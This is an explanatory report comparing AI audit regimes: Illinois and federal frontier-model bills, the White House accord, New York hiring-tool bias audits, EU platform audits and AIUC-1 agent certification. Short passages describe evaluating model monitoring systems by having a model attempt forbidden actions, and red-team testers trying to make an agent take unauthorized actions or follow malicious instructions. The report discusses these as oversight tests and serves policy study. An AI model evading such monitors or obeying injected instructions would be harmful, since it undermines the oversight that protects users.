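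The compliance audit would apply to frontier developers with revenues over $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending in the previous three years. Developers with revenues over $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also need the assessment. The drafters reused much of the Illinois wording in the compliance audit rule but replaced "auditing standards" with the even looser "auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods".

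Suppose the company that develops Dosewell's language model is big enough that both checks apply to it. To guard against biological weapons, the company's framework requires staff to ask each model 200 biology questions before release. If the model answers more than 80% correctly, they must add a filter that blocks dangerous requests. The new model scores 74%, so the company releases it without the filter. The company then passes its compliance audit, in which an auditor inspects the records, re-marks a sample of the answers and confirms that the right people signed the decision.

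The licensed organisation then looks at the rule itself. It finds that the questions came from textbooks and that staff tried only one style of prompt. With better prompts, the model scores 88%. In a supervised trial with a harmless microbe, novices using the model complete a difficult laboratory step much more often than novices using a search engine. The organisation concludes that the company's test misses the danger and that releasing the model without a filter is too risky, so the company fails the assessment even though it kept all its promises.

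Conversely, a developer might break its promise by skipping an outside test that its framework requires, but still protect the model well enough to satisfy the licensed organisation that its safeguards are adequate.

Adequacy is harder to judge than compliance. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. For example, a model's use in medical research might be expected to save 50 lives a year, while the worst plausible attack would kill 20,000 people. If the model raises the yearly chance of that attack by one in 10,000, the expected loss is two lives a year and the model passes, but if the increase is one in 100, the expected loss is 200 lives a year and it fails. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to say confidently which figure is right.

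Another weakness of the criterion is that, read literally, it lets a developer skip cheap precautions when the benefits already outweigh the risk. Suppose the benefits outweigh an expected loss of 20 lives a year, and a cheap filter would reduce that loss to two. The developer could still leave the filter out. A better criterion would also require the developer to have taken every precaution worth its cost.

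The bill would require applicants for a licence to submit their benchmarks and methods to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also set minimum requirements for assessments. Developers would choose which licensed organisation to hire, so they might look for a lenient one. To counter this, the Under Secretary would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the organisation had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The bill would also give licensed organisations broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. This immunity might attract more applicants, but it would also remove one reason for them to be careful.

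The bill sets clearer penalties for developers that violate their own framework than for those with inadequate safeguards. Violations could bring penalties of up to $1 million a day. After a bad assessment, the developer has 14 days to tell the organisation what it has done or will do, and the organisation then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The listed fines cover matters such as refusing access or failing to respond, but not weak safeguards. Regulations could still make corrective action compulsory. The organisation must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use.

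The FRONTIER Act has not become law. Its July 22, 2026 text leaves the bill number and committee blank. Two months later, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress was at an impasse over AI and that President Trump still opposed federal legislation. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

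### An accord without definitions

The White House accord depends on the companies' willingness to keep it. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" also assesses whether the controls work. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

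The word "or" gives companies a wide choice. An auditor might read the records of a monitoring system and find that staff responded to 98% of its alerts within an hour. An evaluator might get a model to attempt 500 forbidden actions and find that the system detected only 60%. Both would have assessed whether the control works, and the company could commission whichever it preferred.

In November, Avani Desai criticised the accord in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) for not defining who is qualified to make the independent assessments it calls for, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise through checks of very different rigour. The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. The firm would probably gain business from a rule that favoured accredited assessors.

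The criticism is still plausible. The accord is two pages long and one page holds the signatures, which leaves little room for definitions, and Mascellino's account of the four layers includes none. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) adds that the accord names no auditors. Desai's remedies deserve more caution than the diagnosis. Accreditation can show that a firm follows proper procedures, but many of the people best able to find a dangerous capability work at research groups that have never sought accreditation. Desai partly accepts this, arguing that the work needs the skills of both technical evaluators and assurance professionals.

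The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration on December 3. By the first deadline, December 31, 2026, they will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This wording no longer mentions evaluators. It also seems to give the auditor a new job, since monitoring a model's safety means watching the model continuously, while the September accord asked for an assessment of the company's controls.

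The promise can also be read as giving the monitoring only to the internal team, and a company could keep it on either reading. The headline of Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the monitoring to the auditors, but a table in the article gives it to the internal team and lists hiring an auditor separately, with no stated purpose.

The companies must hire their auditors by the end of December but have until January 31, 2027 to put minimum standards for their controls in place, so an auditor could be under contract for up to a month with no agreed standard to audit against. The companies will write those standards themselves. Stan notes that the agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

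### Disclosure in California and New York, testing in Europe

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), SB 315 closely follows earlier laws in California and New York, but the annual audit is new. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they approach using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also summarise how far "third-party evaluators" took part in assessing it. New York's RAISE Act contains similar duties.

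Neither state requires an outsider to reach a conclusion about the developer. A company would have to disclose that an outside laboratory took part whether the laboratory used the model for two days or had full access for three months. These disclosures are useful to readers if they include the time, access and methods. Readers would learn little from a sentence confirming only that "third-party evaluators participated".

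The European Union's AI Act uses "conformity assessment" to mean showing that a high-risk system, such as one that sorts job applications, meets the Act's requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and other matters. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider carries out the assessment itself, although the term suggests an outside inspector. Some biometric systems need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for this work.

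Frontier models come under a different part of the Act. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to perform "model evaluation" using state-of-the-art methods, and to conduct and document "adversarial testing". The Act's list of definitions includes neither term. An annex gives red teaming as an example of adversarial testing and mentions both internal and external testing, so a developer could apparently meet the Act's own wording with a red team made up of employees.

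The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Developers can choose to sign it and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their riskiest models. They don't need the independent evaluators if the model is similar in safety to one that has already been through the process, or if they search early and can't find suitable evaluators. The second exception is realistic because few people can do this work, but a company that offers evaluators poor terms may find it easier to qualify for it.

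An outside evaluator under the Code examines the model, while an auditor in Illinois examines the company's compliance. The evaluator could find that a model gives dangerous help with a virus even though the company's paperwork is complete, and the auditor could find that nobody approved the release of a harmless model. A developer that operates in both places will be able to describe itself as independently checked in each, but neither check can replace the other.

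### The case for leaving the terms open

Lawmakers have good reason not to specify methods. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, 19 months before the first audits can begin. If the bill had named a benchmark, the best models might score close to 100% by then, or developers might have trained their models to do well on it. A detailed law could require companies to keep paying for a test that competent evaluators no longer used, and amending the law could take years. Narrow definitions could also shut out new kinds of examiners in a field that already has too few.

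Benchmarks go out of date much faster than the other parts of a check. A legislature can decide today whether the examiner may have designed the controls under review, who sees the unredacted report, and whether the examiner may use the model itself. It can also require a statement of how much confidence the conclusion deserves. New models wouldn't make any of these rules obsolete. Many of the gaps in SB 315 and the White House accord concern rules of this kind, so rapid changes in testing methods don't justify them.

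The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a sensible division between what the law settles and what it leaves for later. It would fix the main question in law, give the Under Secretary 180 days to write minimum requirements for assessments, and make each licensed organisation explain how its methods will keep pace with the technology. An organisation whose methods became obsolete would lose its licence. How well this works would depend on a government office that doesn't exist yet and would have to recruit people whom AI companies also want to hire. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 likewise left the details of red teaming to later guidelines, and his successor rescinded the order.

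Auditors develop standards partly by doing audits and arguing about the results, so waiting for settled standards, as TechNet's objection might imply, could delay the standards themselves. Illinois has allowed some room for this process. From January 2029, a year after the audits begin, its emergency management agency must publish an annual report that includes any changes to the Act it recommends. By then the agency should have some redacted audit reports to compare, and if two auditors have understood "substantially complied" differently, it may be able to see that in their reports.

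## Two audit mandates in operation: New York hiring tools and European platforms

New York City and the European Union already have several years of audit reports to compare, while Illinois will have none until 2028. New York City has required "bias audits" of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the largest online platforms in the EU published their first yearly audits in late 2024. A New York bias auditor calculates ratios and doesn't have to judge them, while a European auditor must conclude whether a platform met each of its legal duties.

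### What a New York bias auditor computes

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or candidates for promotion. They must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use it. The audit must test whether the tool's results differ by sex, race and ethnicity, and the city's rules prescribe the calculation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

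Suppose Dosewell's maker opens a New York office and uses software to choose which applicants to interview. The software selects 100 of 200 men (50%) and 60 of 200 women (30%). The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate, so the women's ratio is 0.30/0.50, or 0.60. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of sex and race.

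US federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the company could publish its 0.60 and keep using the software without breaking that law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined 116 published bias audits and objected that such measures don't reflect how employers use the tools. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the company interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for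 men and 4% for women, and the ratio is 0.25.

The calculation also doesn't measure validity, which is whether the tool picks people who would do the job well. Software that chose applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 in a large sample. The required calculation doesn't cover disability, age or religion, and auditors may leave out any racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

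Applicants who don't state their sex or race can also make the ratios misleading. If 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.90. If 30 of another 100 applicants of unknown sex also advance, and all 100 are women, the women's selection rate is 75 out of 200 and their ratio falls to 0.75. That assumption is extreme, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often be hiding ratios below 0.8.

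A bias audit measures one kind of bias and leaves the judgement to the reader, so many accountants would call it a measurement rather than an audit. It can't prove that hiring software is free of racial and gender bias, though some news reports when the law took effect described it as making companies prove this.

### 391 employers, 18 reports

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to find out how many employers were complying. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. The employers were a random sample from a list of 511, most of which had hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked the students' findings, and Consumer Reports emailed employers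 to ask whether the search had missed anything.

Eighteen employers had published an audit report, 13 had published a notice, and 11 had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published a report.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because an employer needs an audit only if its tool replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose one company gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and an interviewer's rating 60%, and another company using the same software reverses the weights. Only the second company needs an audit.

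Outsiders can't tell why an employer has published no report. It may not use an automated hiring tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the public can count employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used these tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers backing away from the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law.

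Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors whom Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, violate that rule. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer could have a financial reason not to publish, since a federal discrimination case could cost far more than the highest fine, which is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers are hiding bad results, but the pattern is what one would expect if they were.

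The study was limited because employers that hire Cornell graduates offer mostly professional jobs, the students couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies, and the law was only a few months old. But the number of reports stayed low. By November 2024, after more than a year of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports, which included audits from only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

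### Who counts as an auditor

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors liked the spirit of the law but didn't think it worked well. One called it "the first pancake", meaning that the first attempt always comes out badly and later ones depend on it. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said software vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow its definition of a tool.

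The meaning of independence was just as unclear. The law bars an auditor from having a financial stake in the employer or the tool, but some employers had their own staff do the audit, arguing that another department counted as independent. The interviewees also disagreed about whether an auditor may advise a client. Some sold recommendations along with the audit and saw no conflict. Two thought an auditor must never give advice, and refused to call themselves auditors because they gave it. Accountants would mostly agree with those two, since American law bars a company's financial auditor from selling it certain other services.

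The interviewees offered four services. Some prepared a company's data for an audit, some did the calculations and wrote the report, some recommended fixes, and some certified that another firm had done the audit properly. An employer that asked several firms about a "bias audit" could receive offers for different work.

Auditors also had trouble getting data, because the law places its duties on employers but the software vendor often holds the data, and auditors had to press vendors to release it. One client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed a 50/50 split because the national population is roughly half male, although the city forbids inferred data. One auditor said the city's guidance on sampling was so thin that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

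Not every auditor agreed to an interview, and those who did have a commercial interest in stricter rules, which would bring them more work. Still, they had little to gain by admitting how easily an auditor could manipulate the results. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) have the same commercial interest because they work for an auditing company. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they describe the law's tests as a minimum and want other cities to address the law's limitations.

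### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144. Government auditors use "audit" to mean an examination of how well a public body does its job, and this one examined whether the department had an effective system for enforcing the law. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", a firmer verdict than Local Law 144 requires from any bias auditor.

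Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, studied the department's procedures and made test calls to 311, the city's public hotline. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls never reached the department. On one call, the hotline told the caller to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

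The Comptroller's staff also rechecked the department's review of 32 companies' published bias audits. They found at least 17 potential problems where the department had found one, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies had published the results.

The department evidently missed a lot, but nobody has fully investigated the 17 potential violations. All 32 companies had published an audit, because the department took their names from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. So the comparison doesn't cover employers that should have published an audit and didn't.

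The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising better handling of complaints and more help from the city's technology office. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the problems the Comptroller had identified. Its claim about non-compliance is weak, because a shortage of complaints is poor evidence of compliance when most test complaints get lost.

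Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely attempts it.

### What went wrong in New York

If the city had called the exercise a "bias measurement", news reports might have been more accurate and people would have argued less over who is an auditor. But the 373 employers without a published report would have had the same reasons not to publish one. A clearer definition of "audit" would have helped most with independence, by ruling out audits by a company's own staff.

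If the city had instead required auditors to fail any tool with a ratio below 0.8, the reports would have been easier to use, but an employer with a bad tool would have had even more reason to decide that the law didn't cover it. There are so few reports probably mainly because employers can decide whether the law covers their tools, although null compliance makes this impossible to measure. Wright and colleagues propose that the law cover any system that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result, which would remove most of that discretion.

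Weak enforcement explains why poor audits went unchallenged. It explains less about why other employers disclosed nothing, since an inspector would still have to establish how much weight a company gave to a score. Employers choose and pay their auditors, and two people interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that broader consulting was more lucrative than the audit. The effect of payment is harder to judge, because nobody has compared these auditors with a group paid in some other way.

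Readers also cannot tell from the published reports whether discrimination in hiring has gone up or down. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research into how hiring tools affect employees.

### Europe's rules for auditing platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has stricter rules for online platforms and search engines that at least about 10% of the EU's population visits every month. Article 37 requires the companies that run them to have an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers duties that range from removing illegal content to protecting children, as well as any voluntary codes of conduct the company has joined.

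The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) explains how to audit the platforms. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but may not influence its methods or conclusions. It must give the auditor access to data, staff, premises and computer systems. The Commission warns platforms against hiring firms that have advised them on the matters under audit, though a firm that audits a platform's financial accounts may also conduct this audit.

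The auditor must reach reasonable assurance, the stronger of the accountants' two levels, which the Commission defines as "high but not absolute". For each duty, the conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails one duty out of 60 gets the same overall opinion as one that fails them all, and readers need the separate conclusions to tell the two apart. If the auditor can't reach reasonable assurance on a duty, the report must explain why. Accountants call this outcome a disclaimer of opinion, and it means the auditor doesn't know whether the platform complied.

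The weakest part of these rules is how they set the audit criteria. The platform tells the auditor what benchmarks it uses to check its own compliance, and the auditor bases the criteria on them. Suppose a video platform must handle reports of illegal content promptly, and decides that this means within ten days in 90% of cases. The auditor samples the reports, finds that 93% were handled within ten days, and concludes that the platform complied. If the auditor thinks ten days is too slow, the regulation's preamble treats that as a reason for a "positive with comments" opinion. Illinois developers will have similar influence over their audits through the frameworks they write for themselves.

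The Commission reasons that such comments can help a platform improve its benchmarks, since the auditor can draw on official guidance, court rulings and its own expertise. Any improvement would come too late for someone relying on this year's report.

### Four reports from the first round

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how auditors handled three duties in four reports from the first round of audits, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. Both accountancy firms used ISAE 3000, the accountants' general standard for assurance work.

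| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that users could easily find and change the options | Lacked the evidence to say whether the options worked throughout the period |
| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | Reported validating how YouTube tells minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figure | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, because of a Commission case |
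| Allow no targeting by sensitive data, such as health | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Noted that contracts made others responsible for the data in a campaign | Tested whether the system blocked advertisements with banned keywords |

For the first duty, EY's auditors checked whether the options had an effect on YouTube, but on Facebook and Instagram they checked whether the options existed. For the second, the Act bans this advertising when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor, but doesn't define the phrase. The Facebook and Instagram audits used a definition that counts a 13-year-old who claims to be 18 as an adult.

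Solarova and colleagues notice that auditors who admitted the limits of their work gave less favourable conclusions, while claims with little published support received positive ones. They are right to worry about the incentive this creates. But only one of the four reports came from KPMG, so the comparison can't show whether KPMG was stricter or TikTok supplied less evidence. KPMG wrote that it couldn't obtain enough evidence to assess all the changes to TikTok's recommender systems. An auditor should disclose that, but the disclosure isn't a finding that TikTok broke the law.

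The sample also leaves out other published audits listed in *Doing Audits Right* (2025), including those of Pinterest, Snapchat and Apple's App Store. The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, so EY may have recorded an accuracy figure for YouTube in a confidential annex.

Their objection to the auditors' methods is stronger. Accountants inspect documents, interview staff and test controls at particular moments, which works well for systems that rarely change. Recommender systems change constantly, and a platform's own account of them can be wrong. In research that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who checked only that TikTok offered explanations would have missed that these were false.

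They propose that auditors also use fake accounts, for instance by creating adult and minor accounts with the same interests and comparing the advertisements shown to each. The Commission's rules already allow this, and their preamble recommends tests of algorithmic systems, including data scraping and adversarial testing. But the binding text requires auditors to test compliance with a duty directly only when they have reasonable doubts or consider a test necessary, so an auditor who trusts the platform's paperwork can skip the test.

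### What a clear definition didn't fix

The Commission defined much of what New York left vague, including the level of assurance, the possible conclusions and the auditor's access, but the auditors still produced results that are hard to compare. This is fairly good evidence that defining "audit" doesn't solve the problem by itself. Part of the dispute does come from different meanings of the word. Solarova and colleagues want tests of how a platform behaves, as in an outside algorithm audit, while the firms carried out an accountant's assurance engagement.

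The lack of clear criteria seems to matter more. Phrases such as "reasonable certainty" and "plain and intelligible language" have no agreed measure, so platforms and auditors supply their own. In 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on protecting minors, which should give later auditors more criteria to apply. Solarova and colleagues accept that very detailed standards could become too rigid for platforms that differ widely and keep changing.

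Every platform pays its own auditor, so the effect of payment is as hard to assess in Europe as in New York. KPMG's report shows that a paid auditor can withhold a favourable conclusion, but one case can't show how often auditors feel pressure to give one. Rotating the firms or paying auditors from public funds might reduce that pressure, and Solarova and colleagues think researchers have neglected both ideas.

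Enforcement is less of a weakness in Europe, where the Commission treats audits as one source of information among several and can open its own investigations. But in its audit of TikTok, KPMG gave no opinion on the protection of minors because of the Commission's case, so the public learned least from the audit about a subject that already worried the regulator.

The latest European risk reports came out at the end of 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call such reports legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Their publication, Tech Policy Press, has built a free library that lets an AI assistant search the reports and cite the relevant pages. New York's reports are harder to study because the city keeps no public collection. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and processing them, and noticed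 that some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

The European audits will soon cover ChatGPT, which the Commission added to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A newly listed service's first audit period starts four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the auditor has a year from then to complete the report. ChatGPT's first report should therefore be ready by about December 2027, and companies have three months to publish, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal website. OpenAI will have to give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance before the audit starts.

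## What buyers receive: certificates, test reports and supplier statements

A hospital can refuse to buy from a supplier, but it can't force the supplier to hire an auditor and open its records, as the European Commission can with a platform. Suppose a hospital considering Dosewell asks for "an independent AI audit", and Dosewell's maker sends four genuine documents.

| Document | What it supports | What the hospital still doesn't know |
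|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | An accountant's opinion that the company's controls over its computer systems worked from January to June | Whether Dosewell's answers are correct |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company manages its AI work as the standard requires | How good the resulting product is |
| Benchmark table | The licensed model got 91% on a pharmacy exam, more than three rivals | How the finished assistant performs with patients |
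| Red-team summary | Five contractors found 14 faults in two weeks, and the company fixed 11 | What the other three faults are, and how many the contractors missed |

None of these documents shows how often Dosewell will give the hospital's patients a wrong dose. The company still answered the request, because the accountant and the certifier were both independent and many people would call the work of either one an audit. The hospital asked for an independent examiner without saying what to examine or what would count as failing, so the company could send whatever it already had.

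The hospital could instead ask an examiner with no stake in the sale to test the version of Dosewell it plans to use. The examiner would draw 2,995 questions at random from those patients ask the hospital's pharmacists. If none of the answers were harmful, the hospital could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 0.1%. But at two minutes each, a pharmacist would need about 100 hours to mark the answers. Few buyers can spend that long on every product, which helps explain the appeal of a certificate that a supplier can send to all its customers.

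### What a SOC 2 report covers

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, sets the rules for SOC 2. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* calls the work an "assertion-based examination". The supplier describes its system and asserts that its controls meet AICPA's criteria, and an independent accountant gives an opinion on that assertion. The criteria cover security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity" (whether a system processes data completely and accurately). A report can cover security alone, so the hospital should check which subjects Dosewell's maker chose.

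A SOC 2 Type I report covers the design of a company's controls on a single date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of time. The software company DuploCloud announced a Type II report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate together. According to Trend Hunter's *DuploCloud Completes Its SOC 2 Type II Examination*, the report concerned controls over security and related matters, and the certificate concerned how the company manages AI.

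Suppose the accountant samples 40 people who left Dosewell's maker during the period and finds that two could still open patients' records a month after leaving. A Type II report describes such tests and their results, so the hospital would learn of this risk to confidentiality. But the accountant could test every control without ever asking Dosewell about a medicine.

AICPA has proposed adding AI to the SOC 2 criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists new "points of focus", including monitoring of models, manipulation through prompts, tampering with training data, and the risks of automated decisions. Points of focus suggest what an accountant might consider, and the existing criteria don't require the accountant to address each one. If AICPA approves the changes, they will apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, though suppliers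 may adopt them earlier. An accountant could then confirm that Dosewell's maker does a weekly review of attempts to manipulate the assistant, but the accountant's opinion still wouldn't show how many attempts succeed.

### A certificate for AI agents

An AI agent can take actions as well as answer questions. Dosewell would become an agent if its maker let it reorder patients' medicines. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, publishes a private standard for agents called AIUC-1. The company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*.

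The supplier chooses which agent to submit. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that publishes security guidance, says AIUC's staff then help the supplier find and close gaps in its policies and safeguards. An outside firm such as BSI, the British standards body, audits the supplier's controls. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, reviews all the material and issues the certificate. The whole process usually takes four to eight weeks.

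In July 2026, AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation*, which reproduces the standard's requirements, to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. The standard requires outside experts to test, at least every three months, whether the agent invents facts, produces harmful or irrelevant output, or takes unauthorized actions. A tester might try to make Dosewell order sleeping pills on another patient's account. Such tests are much closer to what the hospital wants to know than anything in a SOC 2 report.

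The hospital would still need to read the results, because suppliers must have these tests done but the requirements set no maximum failure rate. One of AIUC's examples of irrelevant output is "healthcare advice", which is exactly what Dosewell is for, so the tester would have to redefine the test to get a meaningful result. For some risks, documentation may be enough to meet the requirements. For example, a supplier must "implement or document guardrails" to prevent an agent from helping with chemical or biological weapons.

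AIUC calls the quarterly tests "technical evaluations", while the Cloud Security Alliance calls them "red-teaming" that signals "independent validation" of the agent. A medical device specialist would take "validation" to mean evidence that Dosewell suits its intended use, which a search for ways to break it can't provide. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to audit firms, announced its certificate by saying that its agents have traceability, human oversight and guardrails "in the core of how they work", and added, "That's what AIUC-1 certifies." AIUC was more cautious, telling the FSB that certification differs from assurance and that neither guarantees safety.

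### The accountants' joint offering

In October 2026, AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. They claim it is the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). The headline combines "assurance" and "certification", two terms that AIUC had asked the FSB to keep separate.

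The combination makes sense because an accountant can find out whether a supplier responds to alerts but can't easily tell whether its agent will obey a malicious instruction, and a technical tester has the opposite problem. But it isn't "comprehensive", since a hospital could receive both documents and still not know Dosewell's error rate on its own patients' questions. AIUC similarly told the FSB that a supplier's certificates don't by themselves show that a bank has set up a particular use of AI properly.

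The term "independent" is also debatable. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The supplier picks its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies taking fees from the companies they rated, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

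AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if they certified bad agents. This incentive is strong if AIUC bears a large share of the losses and most certified suppliers buy the insurance, but weak otherwise. Insurance also doesn't address the first step, in which AIUC helps a supplier prepare for tests that AIUC will run. The auditors in New York who refused to advise their clients would see that help as a conflict of interest.

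Desai, the chief executive who criticised the White House accord, calls the joint offering "a promising step". Fieldguide also quotes Desai praising its testing as among the most rigorous Schellman had seen. Schellman was the first auditor AIUC accredited, so the praise comes from a business partner.

The offering is less than two months old, so it is too early to know whether it reduces failures. One test would compare each agent's failure rate before and after certification, on questions that AIUC hadn't shown to the supplier. Comparing incidents involving certified and uncertified agents that do similar work would be weaker evidence, because careful suppliers are probably more likely to seek a certificate and may have fewer incidents anyway.

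### How Evolv described a test

Evolv, a company in Massachusetts, sells AI scanners that screen people for weapons as they walk through. Large stadiums and hundreds of schools in the US use them, as does Manchester Arena in England. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reported that Evolv claimed its scanners could detect all weapons, but that documents from the research firm IPVM suggested they might miss certain knives and bombs. After a 2022 stabbing at a school in Utica, New York, that used the scanners, the superintendent said an investigation had found that Evolv had not designed the system to detect knives.

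In a press release on February 20, 2024, Evolv listed the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of the security service MI5, among testers that had "concluded" that its scanner was "highly effective" against guns and many other weapons. According to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*, the BBC found that NPSA doesn't carry out this type of testing, and Evolv changed its wording to "better reflect the process taken".

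"Tested" was wrong because NPSA doesn't do such testing. "Concluded" was a separate overstatement because it presented a test as a government body's verdict. A buyer might reasonably have thought that British security experts had already judged the scanner good enough.

NPSA does publish test methods that others can follow. Its *Discriminative Metal Detection Systems Test Method* gives manufacturers and buyers a common way to measure and compare systems that look for larger metal weapons. Thruvision, a British company that also makes scanners, described its own testing more carefully in October 2025. According to *UK security firm Thruvision's threat detection system tested by NPSA* (2025), NPSA confirmed that the company had followed the right method and presented its results accurately. The article also says that the method does not produce a pass or fail result.

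The headline of that article repeats Evolv's mistake of confusing "tested by NPSA" with "tested by NPSA's method". Even the accurate description doesn't show how well a scanner performed. It would be true of a scanner that found 98% of handguns and 40% of large knives, and also of one that found nearly all of both.

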